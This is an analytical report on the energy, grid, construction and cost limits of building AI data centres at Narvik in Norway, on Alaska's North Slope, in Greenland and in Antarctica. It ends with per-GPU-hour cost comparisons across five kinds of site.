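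A grid connection that is ready soon can be worth more than cheap power. *AI Has an Energy Problem. The Nordics Offer a Solution*, by the investment firm EQT, argues that technology companies are going north because Europe's main data centre markets have reached the limits of their energy supply and grids. EQT invests in data centres, so it has an interest in this view, but Microsoft's behaviour supports it. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from an Nscale site in England because the power connection was badly delayed. At H100 rental prices, a year's delay costs about $21,000 per GPU, or $630 million for 30,000 GPUs. That is nearly five times what cheap power would save the whole Narvik site in a year.

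### Building at Narvik

Nscale is building in a valley near Bjerkvik, a village in the municipality of Narvik. Perrigo reports that workers blasted away half a hillside to make a flat site, and spent $11 million on a single wall because the rock was too hard for ordinary steel pilings. These costs are small compared with the cost of the chips, which Nscale expects to make up 60–80% of the total cost. The company would not disclose the total, but an estimate by Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, implies more than $10 billion.

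The first phase has a grid allocation of 230 MW, and Nscale hopes to reach 520 MW in total. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) gives the possible total as 290 MW, but that is exactly the difference between the two figures, so the magazine has probably mistaken the size of the extension for the total. Contractors are already preparing the ground for the extension, although Nscale does not yet have the power permit for it.

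In May 2026 Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in bank financing for Narvik, with the option of another $790 million for a further 115 MW. The banks have not committed to the second sum.

The building contractor, Hent, has contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW, less than half of the first phase. It plans to finish them in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (Epoch AI, 2026), which draws on satellite images, gives an earlier timeline. It found no working buildings in July 2026 but projected that two, with 92 MW of computing equipment, would be fully operational by the end of the year.

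The later date seems safer. Nscale's other Norwegian project, at Glomfjord, was six months behind schedule in October, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips*. The causes included leaks in the cooling system, local regulations and construction delays.

Nscale also wants to cool the Narvik site with seawater. Its plan, described in Seglsten (2026), *Nscale vil kjøle ned datasenteret i Narvik med sjøvann*, includes a heat exchange plant, a pumping station and a heated sea pool beside Bjerkvik's small-boat harbour. The electricity saving is probably modest, although Nscale believes it could be considerable. A dry-cooled site in a cold place typically uses only about 5% of its power for cooling, or 12 MW out of 230 MW, and seawater pumps need power too. But even a few megawatts are useful to a site that cannot get a bigger grid connection.

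Norwegian law requires the developer of any data centre above 2 MW to study possible uses for its waste heat and get the study approved before construction starts. NVE, Norway's water and energy directorate, told Nscale in the summer of 2026 that the study was missing. In September it ordered the company to deliver one by 15 November or risk a fine. Inga Nordberg, a director at NVE, called the failure serious and a breach of the Energy Act.

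Most of the heat will probably go to waste, whatever the study finds. Narvik has about 21,000 people, so 230 MW is about 11 kilowatts per resident all year round, enough to heat a house for each of them on a cold day.

### Who will use the site?

Microsoft is Nscale's customer at Narvik, and OpenAI intends to rent computing there from Microsoft. Reports differ because the plan changed. OpenAI held talks with Nscale but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). On 14 April 2026 Nscale (2026) announced it would install more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs at Narvik for Microsoft in 2027, in addition to an earlier Microsoft commitment of $6.2 billion at the same site. Nscale dropped the Stargate name and now manages the project without Aker as a joint-venture partner.

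An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI would still use the Narvik site, but would rent from Microsoft under its existing contracts because that made more financial sense. Fenstad and Teknisk Ukeblad were therefore out of date when they named OpenAI as the customer in September.

In November 2026, Microsoft gave up an option to more than double its contract at an Nscale site in Texas, according to Seglsten (2026) in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*. That decision does not affect Narvik. Microsoft had left another site in October, in Loughton, Essex (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*).

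The Narvik site is unlikely to run only batch work. Jon Tinter of Microsoft said in Nscale's announcement that the site would help meet growing demand from customers "across Europe", which probably includes demand for live services. A site on a mainland fibre network can run both live services and batch work.

### How the surplus ran out

Northern Norway produces about 28 TWh of electricity in a normal year and uses about 20 TWh, according to *Svar på brev* (2026), a June letter from the national grid company, Statnett, to NVE. This surplus of about 8 TWh attracted Nscale. When Perrigo visited a 60 MW hydroelectric plant near Nscale's site in March, its turbine was idle because prices were so low that the operators preferred to save the water.

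Recent years have been unusually wet, which added to that surplus and helped to push prices down. Nearly all the region's power depends on the weather, and Statnett's models put annual production between 23 TWh in the driest year and 32 TWh in the wettest. At today's consumption, that would leave a surplus of 3 to 12 TWh.

The Narvik data centre and Equinor's gas export plant on Melkøya, an island off Hammerfest, will use much of the normal surplus. Equinor plans to close the plant's gas power station and use electricity from the grid instead. Together, the two projects will add 580 MW of demand. Statnett calculates that they will reduce the region's annual balance by 4.5 TWh, including the lost output of the power station. The data centre's first phase accounts for about 1.8 TWh of this if it runs at full load for 8,000 hours a year.

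Power now flows south from the Narvik area about 80% of the time, but Statnett expects that by 2030 it could flow north 80% of the time.

Companies have reserved capacity for many more projects, with 1,150 MW north of Svartisen, a glacier south of Bodø, and almost 1,000 MW in Helgeland, the district south of the glacier. If all these projects were built, they would use about 16 TWh a year and turn the surplus of 8 TWh into a deficit of the same size.

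Statnett doesn't expect that to happen. In its *Svarbrev* (2026), a letter to the energy regulator RME, it says it doubts that many of the planned hydrogen and ammonia plants will go ahead. Higher prices would also discourage some demand. In the middle scenario of Statnett's long-term forecast, northern Norway still has a surplus of 5 TWh in 2030 and 1 TWh in 2040.

### A cold, calm day

The tightest limit is the power supply on the coldest winter days, when consumption peaks. A surplus in July does not help then, because much of the far north's hydropower comes from rivers without large reservoirs to store water. Statnett counts wind power as zero on these days because the coldest weather often comes with high pressure and almost no wind, even though wind may be strongest in winter on average. The table gives Statnett's calculation for the area from Narvik northwards.

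| Winter peak | MW |
|---|---|
| Available from local power plants | 1,200 |
| Imports over the lines from the south | 1,050 |
| Total supply | 2,250 |
| Today's peak demand | 1,550 |
| Left for new users | 700 |

New customers do not all use their full allocation at the same moment. Statnett assumes that they draw 85% of it at the peak, so 700 MW can serve roughly 820 MW of new connections, though Statnett gives the figure as 850 MW. The 85% assumption may be optimistic for data centres, because they run at a nearly constant load. Statnett calls it uncertain and plans to study it further.

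Companies have already reserved 300 MW more than the 850 MW available. The two largest projects account for 580 MW, more than two-thirds of the available capacity.

Statnett's earlier estimate included 1,000 MW in the existing grid and another 150 MW from equipment that would control the flow of power on the line to Finland. After a more cautious analysis, it cut the first figure to 850 MW, and it no longer counts the second. The equipment is due in 2032, five years later than first planned, and the current design would do less for the area around Tromsø.

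### The halt on new reservations

In April 2026 Statnett stopped reserving capacity north of Svartisen for new users above 5 MW. High North News' *Alarmed by Power Crisis in Northern Norway* puts the region's consumption at about 1,500 MW and reports that about 30 projects in the queue want another 1,100 MW. Projects with reservations keep them, but if one drops out, Statnett will not pass its capacity to the next in line, so the total can shrink towards a level the grid can supply safely.

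The data centre is a large part of the reason the grid is short of capacity, but there would have been a shortage without it. Wind farms are taking longer to build than Statnett expected, and smaller users are growing quickly. Breakdowns of transmission towers in the winter of 2025 also showed how vulnerable the region is, and the region has an important role in Norwegian and allied defence.

Statnett confirmed the halt in June and said it would reassess the situation every year. It aims to finish a study of new lines and other measures before the summer of 2027. It may also split northern Norway into two price areas, though no earlier than the end of March 2027. After a split, a power shortage in the far north would raise prices most there, giving users in that area a reason to cut back.

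A small data centre could still connect, because Statnett has to keep capacity available for ordinary consumption, which includes users below 5 MW. A 5 MW supply would run about 3,600 H100s. In eastern Finnmark, near the Russian border, the limit is now 1 MW.

The halt and the queues may block some of Nscale's plans. Fenstad reports that the company is waiting for 140 MW at another site in Narvik municipality, near where Kolos planned its data centre. It also wants up to 1 GW at Hemnes in Helgeland. Hemnes is south of Svartisen and outside the halt, but the queue is full and other projects would have to drop out first (Valle, 2026, *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). A 1 GW data centre would use about 8 TWh a year, as much as northern Norway's whole surplus.

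Even reserved grid capacity has been less secure since July 2026, when the Norwegian government became able to move a customer to the front of the queue for national security reasons. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) explains that other companies can lose capacity they have reserved but not yet used, with little prospect of compensation. Having spent money on a building doesn't protect a company that isn't yet connected and using the power. The law firm warns that a site built in phases could lose the capacity for its later phases. The government may well need this authority in the north, since MojaNorwegia's *What’s Next for Electricity in Norway* reports that the lack of grid capacity has affected even the submarine base at Ramsund, near Narvik.

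### Neighbours and competitors

Some local people want the data centre because it uses the power where it is produced. Torkjell Lund, the site manager, grew up in Narvik and told Perrigo that he would rather use the electricity there than send it "to London or Stockholm". The municipality's administrator, Lars Norman Andersen, expects the site to create 200 jobs.

Other industries fear there will be no power left for them. The trade body Seafood Norway and several business groups wrote to the prime minister to demand action, according to Fish Farmer's *Norwegian aquaculture producers demand action on looming northern power crisis*. Eirik Frantzen, who runs the regional energy company Nordkraft, called the halt "one of the worst things Northern Norway has experienced in decades". Nordkraft wants new industrial customers, but it is also Nscale's partner in a company that will manage the Narvik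 facilities, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

Sydvaranger, an iron mine in eastern Finnmark, plans to reopen in early 2027 with fossil-fuelled machines because the grid cannot supply electric ones. Its operations manager, Thomas Bækø, told High North News that the company had hoped for more power in 2032 and must now wait until 2040. Statnett had already told the mine in 2022 that no more power was available, and the worst bottleneck is in the local grid, so the Narvik data centre did not create the shortage.

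The data centre is more likely to affect other users through prices. Tor Reier Lilleholt of the analysis firm Volue Insight expects power prices in northern Norway to double within two to three years, partly because of data centres. If Nscale's price doubled from 3.5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its first phase would cost about $70 million more a year to run. That is only 6% of the yearly income from Microsoft's earlier $6.2 billion commitment, if spread over five years, the average length of Nscale's initial contracts. A fish processor or a mine might not be able to absorb the same doubling. Statnett warns that new users who can pay more may push out existing ones.

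Statnett, Norway's grid operator, has to treat all sectors equally in the ordinary queue for grid connections, and the energy ministry told Argus that it had no plans to change this. Lars Haltbrekken, a left-wing member of parliament, objects that data centre developers need legal permits only from local authorities. His party supported a bill that would have let the government block data centres, but it failed to win a majority.

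Batch computing could take up less of the scarce grid capacity, because it can pause on the few days when the grid is short. High prices alone probably won't make operators pause. In Statnett's simulations, users have to disconnect when the winter price reaches €400 per megawatt-hour, or roughly 45 US cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner of H100s would keep them running at any price up to $1.83 per kilowatt-hour. Statnett therefore expects to make wide use of contracts that let it limit a customer's supply, and of automatic switches that disconnect selected users when a line fails. The contracts suit batch work better, as long as they leave time to save a checkpoint.

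### Sweden, Finland and Iceland

Only some of the projects in the queue have to be in northern Norway, and Statnett expects others to look elsewhere. Moving south within Norway may not help much, because Riksrevisjonen, Norway's auditor general, found in *Kapasiteten i strømnettet* that the grid was fully booked in large parts of the country. Nationwide, data centres have reserved 3.5 gigawatts and are queuing for another 5.4, though the government doubts that companies will build all of it.

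Northern Sweden has more power to spare, at similarly low prices, and its surplus supplies southern Sweden and exports. Statnett sees it as the main source of extra power for northern Norway too, and a new line from Helgeland would support about 700 MW of additional demand on the Norwegian side. A data centre in northern Sweden would therefore compete for some of the same electricity. Sweden's grid company, Svenska kraftnät, expects the national surplus to fall by 65% to 12 TWh by 2030. Sweden also ended its reduced electricity tax for data centres in 2023.

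Finland gets more of its power from nuclear plants and wind farms than from rivers, so electricity prices vary widely with the weather. Such prices suit batch work better than live services, if the operator is willing to leave chips idle when power is expensive. Argus reports a forecast that Finnish data centres will use about 4 TWh in 2030, twice as much as in 2024. At Hamina, on the south coast, Google took over an old paper mill that already had a seawater tunnel, which it uses for cooling.

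Iceland's power is cheap under long-term contracts, but the island cannot import electricity in a dry year. When its reservoirs ran low in the winter of 2021–22, the state power company, Landsvirkjun, cut supplies to data centres, aluminium smelters and fishmeal factories. It also turned away new cryptocurrency miners. An AI developer who wants a large supply there will probably have to wait for new power plants, or accept a contract that lets Landsvirkjun reduce the supply when water is short.

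## What would it take to build at large scale in the high Arctic?

A developer in the high Arctic has to build a power station, a gas pipeline and a small town before the first computer can run. By November 2026, STAK Energy's project on Alaska's North Slope had land and a gas supplier but had not announced a customer, turbines or financing. The project could cost well over $100 billion at its full size of 3 GW, mostly for chips. Greenland's best-known proposal is at a much earlier stage, and Antarctica's environmental rules would make a commercial data centre there very hard to approve.

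### What STAK has and what it lacks

STAK Energy wants to burn natural gas close to the fields that produce it. Without a pipeline to buyers, the oil companies there pump most of their gas back underground to maintain pressure, or burn it to run their own equipment. STAK's *Cumulative Impact Analysis* (2026), written for the state's review of the company's land lease, puts the recoverable gas in the Prudhoe Bay field alone at up to 26 trillion cubic feet.

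In March 2026 STAK Energy proposed about 1 GW of gas turbines, starting in late 2028. By November it planned nearly 3 GW, with first power in 2030 and expansion through 2032. On 5 November STAK Energy (2026) announced a 15-year agreement to buy gas from ExxonMobil, and five days later the state approved a 50-year lease.

The table shows the project's status in mid-November, according to Alaska News' *STAK says ExxonMobil signed 15-year gas deal* (2026), Nexithon Technologies' *STAK Energy Turns Stranded North Slope Gas* (2026) and the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska approves 50-year land lease for large natural gas-powered data center* (2026).

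| Part of the project | In place | Missing or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 50-year lease approved | Rent, which depends on an appraisal |
| Gas | 15-year agreement with ExxonMobil | Price, volume, source field and start date |
| Pipeline | – | Right of way and state approval |
| Turbines | – | Supplier |
| Permits | – | State air permit, federal wetlands permit and others |
| Customer | – | Any named company |
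| Financing | – | Any announced source |

The gas agreement is progress, because the two companies had only a preliminary one in January. If deliveries start in 2030, the agreement would last until 2045, long enough for about three generations of chips.

The biggest gap is probably the lack of a customer. Nscale had Microsoft's commitment at Narvik before it announced its bank loans, and lenders will presumably want a similar commitment before they lend to a 12-person company with a far riskier site. Ordering turbines is nearly as urgent. If a gas plant takes four years, as Newkirk and colleagues assume, even one ordered in December 2026 would not produce power until the very end of 2030.

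### The $500 million and the rest of the bill

STAK Energy's development plan gives $500 million as the cost of only the site studies, engineering, gravel road and pad, and first camp. Brooks (2026), in *Alaska approves 50-year land lease for large natural gas-powered data center*, also describes it as the cost of initial site development. The Sentinel's story and Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas-powered data center planned for remote Alaskan Arctic* (2026) instead give it as the cost of the project.

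The table gives rough figures for the rest. STAK's founder, Sparrow Mahoney, told a conference in May that the first phase of power infrastructure could cost about $20 billion, according to Alaska News. The figures in the other two rows are this report's earlier unit costs multiplied by 3 GW, with no adjustment for Arctic conditions.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Site preparation | $0.5 billion | STAK's development plan |
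| Power infrastructure, first phase | $20 billion | Mahoney |
| Data centre buildings | $30 billion | $10,000 per kilowatt |
| 2.16 million GPUs with servers and network | $86 billion | $40,000 per GPU |

The total is about $137 billion, and the $500 million is less than 0.4% of it. Cape Fear Advisors' per-megawatt costs give a similar total of $129–171 billion.

Mahoney's $20 billion figure also suggests that the power would not be cheap even if the fuel were free. If that money paid for all 3 GW, running at 90% of capacity, repaying it over 20 years at 7% interest would add about 8 cents to each kilowatt-hour before STAK bought any gas. That is above the 7.5-cent limit for a very efficient cold site. If the $20 billion pays for a first phase smaller than 3 GW, the cost per kilowatt-hour is higher.

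A GPU owner could still make money at that price, so the best argument for STAK is that it could supply gigawatts without waiting for a grid connection. Each year of delay weakens that argument, and the project's target has already slipped from 2028 to 2030.

### How efficiently would it use the gas?

STAK is choosing between large turbines of 250–600 MW each and smaller ones of 50–150 MW derived from aircraft engines. Both types produce more power in the cold, typically at least half a per cent more for each degree the temperature drops, because denser air brings more oxygen into the engine.

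STAK Energy's plant would start as a simple-cycle design, which releases its hot exhaust through a chimney. STAK puts the efficiency of this design at 35–42%. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, reaches 55–62%. STAK has left room to add steam turbines later, but says they would take longer to build, would need 40–100 million gallons of water a year, and are unproven in the Arctic.

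Choosing a simple-cycle gas plant over a combined-cycle one uses more gas than the cold saves. A North Slope site with a PUE of 1.071 and a simple-cycle plant at 42% efficiency, the top of the range, would burn 18% more gas for the same computing than a hot site with a PUE of 1.191 and a combined-cycle plant at 55%, the bottom of its range.

STAK's comparison with other data centres also favours STAK. It puts the power needed for cooling at 5–15% of the computing load, compared with "30 to 50 percent or more" farther south. Those southern figures imply a PUE of at least 1.3 to 1.5, well above Google's even in Singapore.

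STAK estimates that the full plant would burn 350–500 million cubic feet of gas a day, which looks low for 3 GW. At the efficiencies it gives, 3 GW at full output would need roughly 560–680 million cubic feet of ordinary pipeline gas a day. Its range better fits a plant of about 2 GW.

Even on STAK's own figures, the project would release about 7–10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. STAK has no plans to capture it, because the North Slope has no pipelines to carry it away and nobody has shown that the rock near the site could store it.

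### A second buyer for the same gas

North Slope gas may not stay stranded, because the proposed $55 billion Alaska LNG project would pipe it south, first for Alaskan customers and later for export. The developer, Glenfarne, has preliminary agreements with all three major North Slope producers, including ExxonMobil. In October the state proposed full leases for the route, but the project still had not closed its financing, signed final contracts or reached a tax deal, according to Alaska News' *State proposes full leases for Alaska LNG pipeline route, replacing conditional leases* (2026).

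Alaska LNG would handle about 3.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day, at least six times what STAK estimates it would use. If they had no other source, the two projects could together empty Prudhoe Bay's 26 trillion cubic feet in about 19 years. Kay Zinngrabe, STAK's chief development officer, dismissed worries about competition in an interview for *How Alaska could become a data center hub* (Trapnell, 2026), saying the team wanted both projects to succeed.

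Trapnell also reports a new federal estimate of up to 96 trillion cubic feet of undiscovered gas across the North Slope. That helps the case for later expansion, but a bank will not lend against undiscovered gas. STAK says it will use fields that already produce.

A conflict over price is more likely. A producer with no other customer has little choice but to accept a low offer, but once it has an export pipeline it can ask for close to the export price. STAK's contract may protect it from that increase for 15 years of its 50-year lease.

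### Building on frozen ground

The site sits on permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year. If ice-rich soil thaws, it slumps and the building sinks with it. North Slope builders therefore spread a thick layer of gravel over the tundra as insulation and put heavy or warm buildings on piles, with a gap underneath for cold air. Where this is not enough, they add thermosyphons, sealed tubes of fluid that carry heat out of the soil all winter without a pump. The fluid evaporates in the ground, rises, condenses in the cold air and runs back down.

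The Alaska Department of Natural Resources' *STAK Energy Corporation ADL 422741 Preliminary Decision* (2026) puts STAK's pad at 640 acres and 7.1 million cubic yards of gravel. ConocoPhillips' Willow, a large oil project farther west, needs 4.2 million. At 20 cubic yards a load, STAK's gravel would take 355,000 truckloads, though the nearest gravel mine is next to the site. The company hopes to cover less ground by leaving strips of tundra between the buildings.

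It plans to finish the pad before installing all the equipment, so that later phases do not disturb working machines. This means paying for much of the groundwork for 3 GW before selling most of the computing.

No data centre of this size has been built on permafrost. STAK Energy estimates that the computers would release 0.7–2.0 GW of heat close to the ground. This estimate also looks low, because 3 GW of computing and cooling would release about 3 GW of heat. The ground on the coastal plain has warmed by 2–4 °C since the late 1970s. STAK has not yet drilled test holes or modelled how the ground would respond, so the cost of the foundations cannot yet be estimated reliably.

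The seasons leave little room for delay.

| Time of year | What builders can do |
|---|---|
| December to April | Haul gravel and build the pipeline from ice roads |
| 20 May to 15 July | No noise-intensive work, because caribou are calving |
| June to September | Compact the gravel, lay drains and test the pipeline |
| A few weeks in late summer | Bring large modules by sea to Prudhoe Bay |

STAK plans to get its permits in the first year, haul gravel in the second winter and have first power in the fourth year. For first power to come in 2030, the first year must be 2027, so the company needs its wetlands permit by about December 2027. If the permit came in May 2028, the gravel trucks would have to wait for the next freeze.

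Building an ice road would take much more water than the finished campus would use in a year, although the project's promoters stress how little water it needs. Each mile of ice road takes 1–3 million gallons, so a road beside a pipeline of 25–90 miles would take 25–270 million gallons. The finished campus would use 2–5 million gallons a year for its staff.

The computers would arrive in prefabricated modules of 20–75 MW, so 3 GW would need 40 to 150 of them. Building the modules in a factory farther south means fewer workers in Arctic camps and less outdoor work in winter. Trucks would bring most of the modules up the Dalton Highway, a gravel road of about 400 miles, and ships would carry the rest. The road is open all year, which is an advantage over sites in Greenland and almost every Arctic village.

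The lease documents list this extra work but not how much it adds to construction costs. As a rough estimate, the $20 billion spread over 3 GW comes to about $6,700 per kilowatt, compared with perhaps $2,000–3,000 for recent gas plants in the rest of the United States. That is two to three times as much, the same multiplier Babar and Sartori give for Arctic wind farms, although Mahoney's figure may include the pipeline.

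### Staff, spares and failing chips

STAK expects up to 1,500 construction workers at the peak, three times as many as in its first application. They would live in camps, and the employer would pay for their flights, food and heating. The company's development plan lists about 60 workers on rotating shifts for the finished campus, while its later analysis lists 50–150.

Both numbers seem low for 3 GW. Narvik's administrator expects 200 jobs at a site less than a fifth of that size. STAK's staff would also have to run a large power station, guard the site and clear snow.

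Chips fail often enough to keep many technicians busy. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and GPUs caused more than half of them. At the same rate, 2.16 million GPUs would have about 600 GPU faults a day. A restart fixes many of these. If one in ten needed a new part, technicians would still make 60 repairs a day throughout the winter.

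An operator can make this easier by keeping spare servers switched on and moving work to them when others fail. Staff can then replace the broken ones in batches. But a 3% reserve of GPUs would cost about $2.6 billion, and the site would need a large heated warehouse for parts that suppliers could deliver overnight to a less remote site. STAK expects to replace its computing equipment every three to six years. With a five-year cycle, trucks would have to bring about 430,000 new GPUs a year.

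Losing the gas supply would be more serious than chip failures. The state's decision lists nine 500-gallon diesel tanks for the backup generators. At the efficiency of a village generator, 4,500 gallons would run a 3 GW site for little more than a minute, so the diesel is for keeping people safe, heating buildings and saving the computing jobs in progress. If the pipeline failed in January, the operator would have to restore it or drain the cooling pipes before they froze.

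The network is a smaller concern. STAK Energy plans redundant fibre-optic links but has not chosen a route or carrier, and it says losing the links would not force the site to shut down. Quintillion's land cable from Prudhoe Bay to Fairbanks is the obvious first link. STAK plans to run live inference and ordinary cloud services as well as batch work such as training.

### Objections and replies

More than 1,200 people and groups responded to the state's proposal to lease the land, and most opposed it. Many objected on environmental grounds. Others doubted that STAK could pay for the project or finish it. The department replied that judging a company's finances was not its job at this stage. It does require a performance bond, which would go towards the cost of restoring the site but not of completing the campus.

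Caribou are a central concern. The site lies in the range of the Central Arctic herd, south of its main calving grounds but on land the herd uses after calving and during the autumn migration. Research has found that caribou with calves avoid roads and pipelines. STAK promises to leave at least seven feet under its pipelines so that animals can pass. It also argues that building beside the highway and the trans-Alaska oil pipeline keeps the damage within an area that industry already uses, and the department agreed.

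The harm to caribou matters especially to the Iñupiat, the Indigenous people of the North Slope, many of whom hunt caribou for food. STAK's study area includes the traditional hunting lands of Nuiqsut and Anaktuvuk Pass, although the site is about 60 miles from the nearest inhabited town. The study rates the combined effect of industry on subsistence as moderate to high, and as moderate after STAK's countermeasures. The company promises consultation, local hiring and an agreement to share benefits with communities, but none of these gives a village the right to refuse.

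Lawsuits by Indigenous groups shaped the review that STAK had to pass. In a 2013 case involving Resisting Environmental Destruction on Indigenous Lands, Alaska's Supreme Court required the state to take a "hard look" at the cumulative effects of such projects. A 2025 case brought by the Orutsararmiut Native Council clarified that the duty covers state-owned resources on state land.

STAK's analysis is a weak basis for a hard look because it relies entirely on existing studies. The company had not yet surveyed the site for wetlands, nesting birds or archaeological remains. The department replied that later permit reviews would cover such details. This is lawful, but a known weakness of approval in stages is that the developer has spent money and the state has a stake in the project by the time the surveys are finished. The department also called the campus "linear-adjacent" to fit it into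 an area plan that favours "linear" projects such as roads and pipelines.

The North Slope Borough gets more than 90% of its tax revenue from industrial property, and uses it for schools and public services. As oil production declines, taxes on a campus full of expensive equipment could replace some of that income. The state also wants revenue from the site, through rent and a fee based on the electricity it produces and uses.

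Governor Dunleavy, who invited the technology companies to Alaska, leaves office in early December 2026. His successor's officials will handle the rent, the air permit and the pipeline route, so the new governor could speed up or slow down the project without changing the lease. The federal government is in favour. *In Fairbanks, Interior Secretary Burgum touts deregulation and data centers* (Herbert, 2026) reports that Alaska has attracted proposals for as many as 15 data centres, and that worries about powering them have led to calls for caution.

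### Exposure to attack

A 3 GW campus would put perhaps $86 billion of computing equipment on one pad, served by one highway and possibly one gas pipeline. The pipeline would run above the tundra for 25 to 90 miles, and nobody could guard all of it. In 2001 a man with a hunting rifle shot a hole in the trans-Alaska oil pipeline, which spilled more than 250,000 gallons and was shut down for days. A similar hole in STAK's pipeline could stop the whole campus.

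Northern Alaska is also close to Russia, and the US military runs radar stations along the coast to watch for aircraft and missiles. The stations give the area some protection but also make it a likely target in a war. An operator can limit its losses in an attack by keeping copies of its models elsewhere, but it could still lose the chips. For a company that mainly fears foreign control of its data, an American site is still safer than a cheaper one abroad.

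### Greenland

Greenland has a lot of potential hydropower but uses very little of it. Its hydroelectric plants have a combined capacity of about 90 MW and serve a few towns, and most settlements are not connected by power lines. The government has offered industry the rights to develop two much larger sites in the west, Tasersiaq and Tarsartuup Tasersua. Officials and investors who describe Greenland as promising for data centres are usually referring to undeveloped sites like these.

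The best-known proposal is for Kangerlussuaq, a former American air base in western Greenland. In January 2026 Drew Horn, a former Trump administration official who runs the minerals company GreenMet, described a data centre that would open with 300 MW in mid-2027 and reach 1.5 GW by the end of 2028. It would run on imported LNG at first and hydropower later.

That timetable is not believable. The first phase alone would need more than three times the output of all Greenland's hydroelectric plants, and a large dam takes many years to plan and build. Until the dam was ready, the site would depend on fuel shipped up a long fjord that freezes in winter, without the usual Arctic advantages of cheap hydropower or local gas. The project would also need a hydropower licence from the government and rights to the land, which nobody in Greenland can own privately.

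The American company Alcoa spent years planning an aluminium smelter near Maniitsoq that would have used the same large rivers, but never built it. The project is a useful warning because an aluminium smelter suits remote hydropower for the same reasons as a training cluster.

Greenland's politics add a risk that Alaska does not have. President Trump has demanded American control of the island, which Greenland's government and Denmark reject. An American data centre with its own port and power station would be hard to separate from that dispute, and a Greenlandic government might refuse it for political reasons. The US already has a space base at Pituffik in the north, so the island would matter in any conflict over the Arctic.

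### Antarctica's legal limits

The Antarctic Treaty's environmental protocol, in force since 1998, makes the continent "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science". It bans mining except for scientific research, so a developer could not copy STAK and drill for local gas. It does not ban business, and tour companies operate there legally, but it requires planners to give priority to science and to protecting the environment, which a commercial data centre would serve poorly.

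A company would first have to assess the environmental effects through its own government. Any activity likely to have more than a "minor or transitory" impact needs a comprehensive environmental evaluation, the most demanding type of study, and a data centre of even a few megawatts would surely need one. The study must consider alternatives, including not going ahead, and a batch computing site could be built almost anywhere else.

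The government then publishes a draft and sends it to all the treaty's parties, with 90 days for comments. It can't let the project proceed until the parties have discussed the draft at their annual meeting, but this can't delay the decision by more than 15 months. The company's own government makes the final decision. The other countries have no formal veto, but the government would have to defend its decision to all of them.

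The protocol also requires operators to remove most of their waste, including batteries and leftover fuel, and to clean up sites they abandon. A data centre that replaced its servers every five years would also have to ship out the old ones.

Even if a project were approved, ownership and secrecy would be problems. The Antarctic Treaty freezes all territorial claims, so no government could grant a lease that every other country recognised, and a lender would have little security for its loan. The treaty also bans military bases and lets observers from other member countries inspect any installation at any time. An AI company that guards its models closely would have to let in inspectors from China or Russia.

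## Which sites come out cheapest when everything is counted?

A data centre on a northern hydropower grid costs about 2% less per GPU-hour than one on an ordinary US grid, but that difference is too small to be sure of. Desert solar power with batteries costs about 16% more than the US grid, gas on Alaska's North Slope about 24% more, and diesel in an Arctic village about 67% more. Chips are the largest cost at every site, so how many hours they run each year affects the cost per GPU-hour far more than the climate does.

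### What an AI data centre costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking account for $26 million of this, and the building, land and power connection for the other $12 million.

Other estimates vary widely. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Bernstein analysts put the cost at about $35 million per megawatt in late 2025, while Nvidia put it at $50–60 million. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a site with the newer Rubin chips to cost up to $47 million per megawatt.

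Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost. Epoch AI modelled a typical 1 GW site owned by a large US technology company and estimated a total cost of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including the cost of capital. The site pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, has a PUE of 1.14 and runs at 71% of capacity on average, so its electricity costs about $0.59 million per megawatt a year, or 7% of the total.

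Foxconn estimates a power bill more than twice as high, at $1.3 million per megawatt a year. A site would pay that much if it ran at full power all year and bought electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even then, electricity would be only about 12% of a Rubin site's yearly cost.

The lifetime of the chips is much less certain than the power bill, and it matters more. Epoch AI's yearly total of $8.5 million per megawatt rises to about $13 million if the computing equipment lasts only three years, and falls to about $7 million if it lasts seven. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, assumes that owners replace their chips every four years.

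### One equation for five sites

A useful GPU-hour is an hour in which a GPU does work that somebody wants. Its full cost is:

cost per useful GPU-hour = (chips + building and power connection + network and other site costs) ÷ (8,760 × utilisation) + power draw × PUE × power price

The costs in the first bracket are yearly amounts per GPU. Epoch AI converts a purchase price to a yearly amount by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price an owner has to pay each year to cover it with interest over the asset's life. It uses 0.24 for servers, roughly what a five-year loan at 6.5% would require, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

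The calculation uses Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs because Epoch AI's costs are for a site full of them. Each GPU is rated at about 1.2 kW, and Epoch AI's multiplier for the rest of the computing equipment brings the total to 2.1 kW. One GPU's share of the capital cost is about $54,600 for computing equipment and $25,200 for the building, or $13,100 and $3,280 a year. At 71% utilisation, the GPU works 6,220 hours a year, so the equipment costs $2.11 per useful hour and the building 53 cents. Electricity adds 20 cents (2.1 kW × 1.14 × 8.34 cents per kWh).

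These figures are higher than the H100 figures in earlier sections. A Blackwell GPU costs more and does more work, and the equation also includes interest, the building and idle hours.

The next table gives the inputs for five sites and marks each assumption with a dagger (†). Every site uses the same chips at the same price and runs at 71% utilisation, a figure that is assumed for the four sites outside the ordinary US grid.

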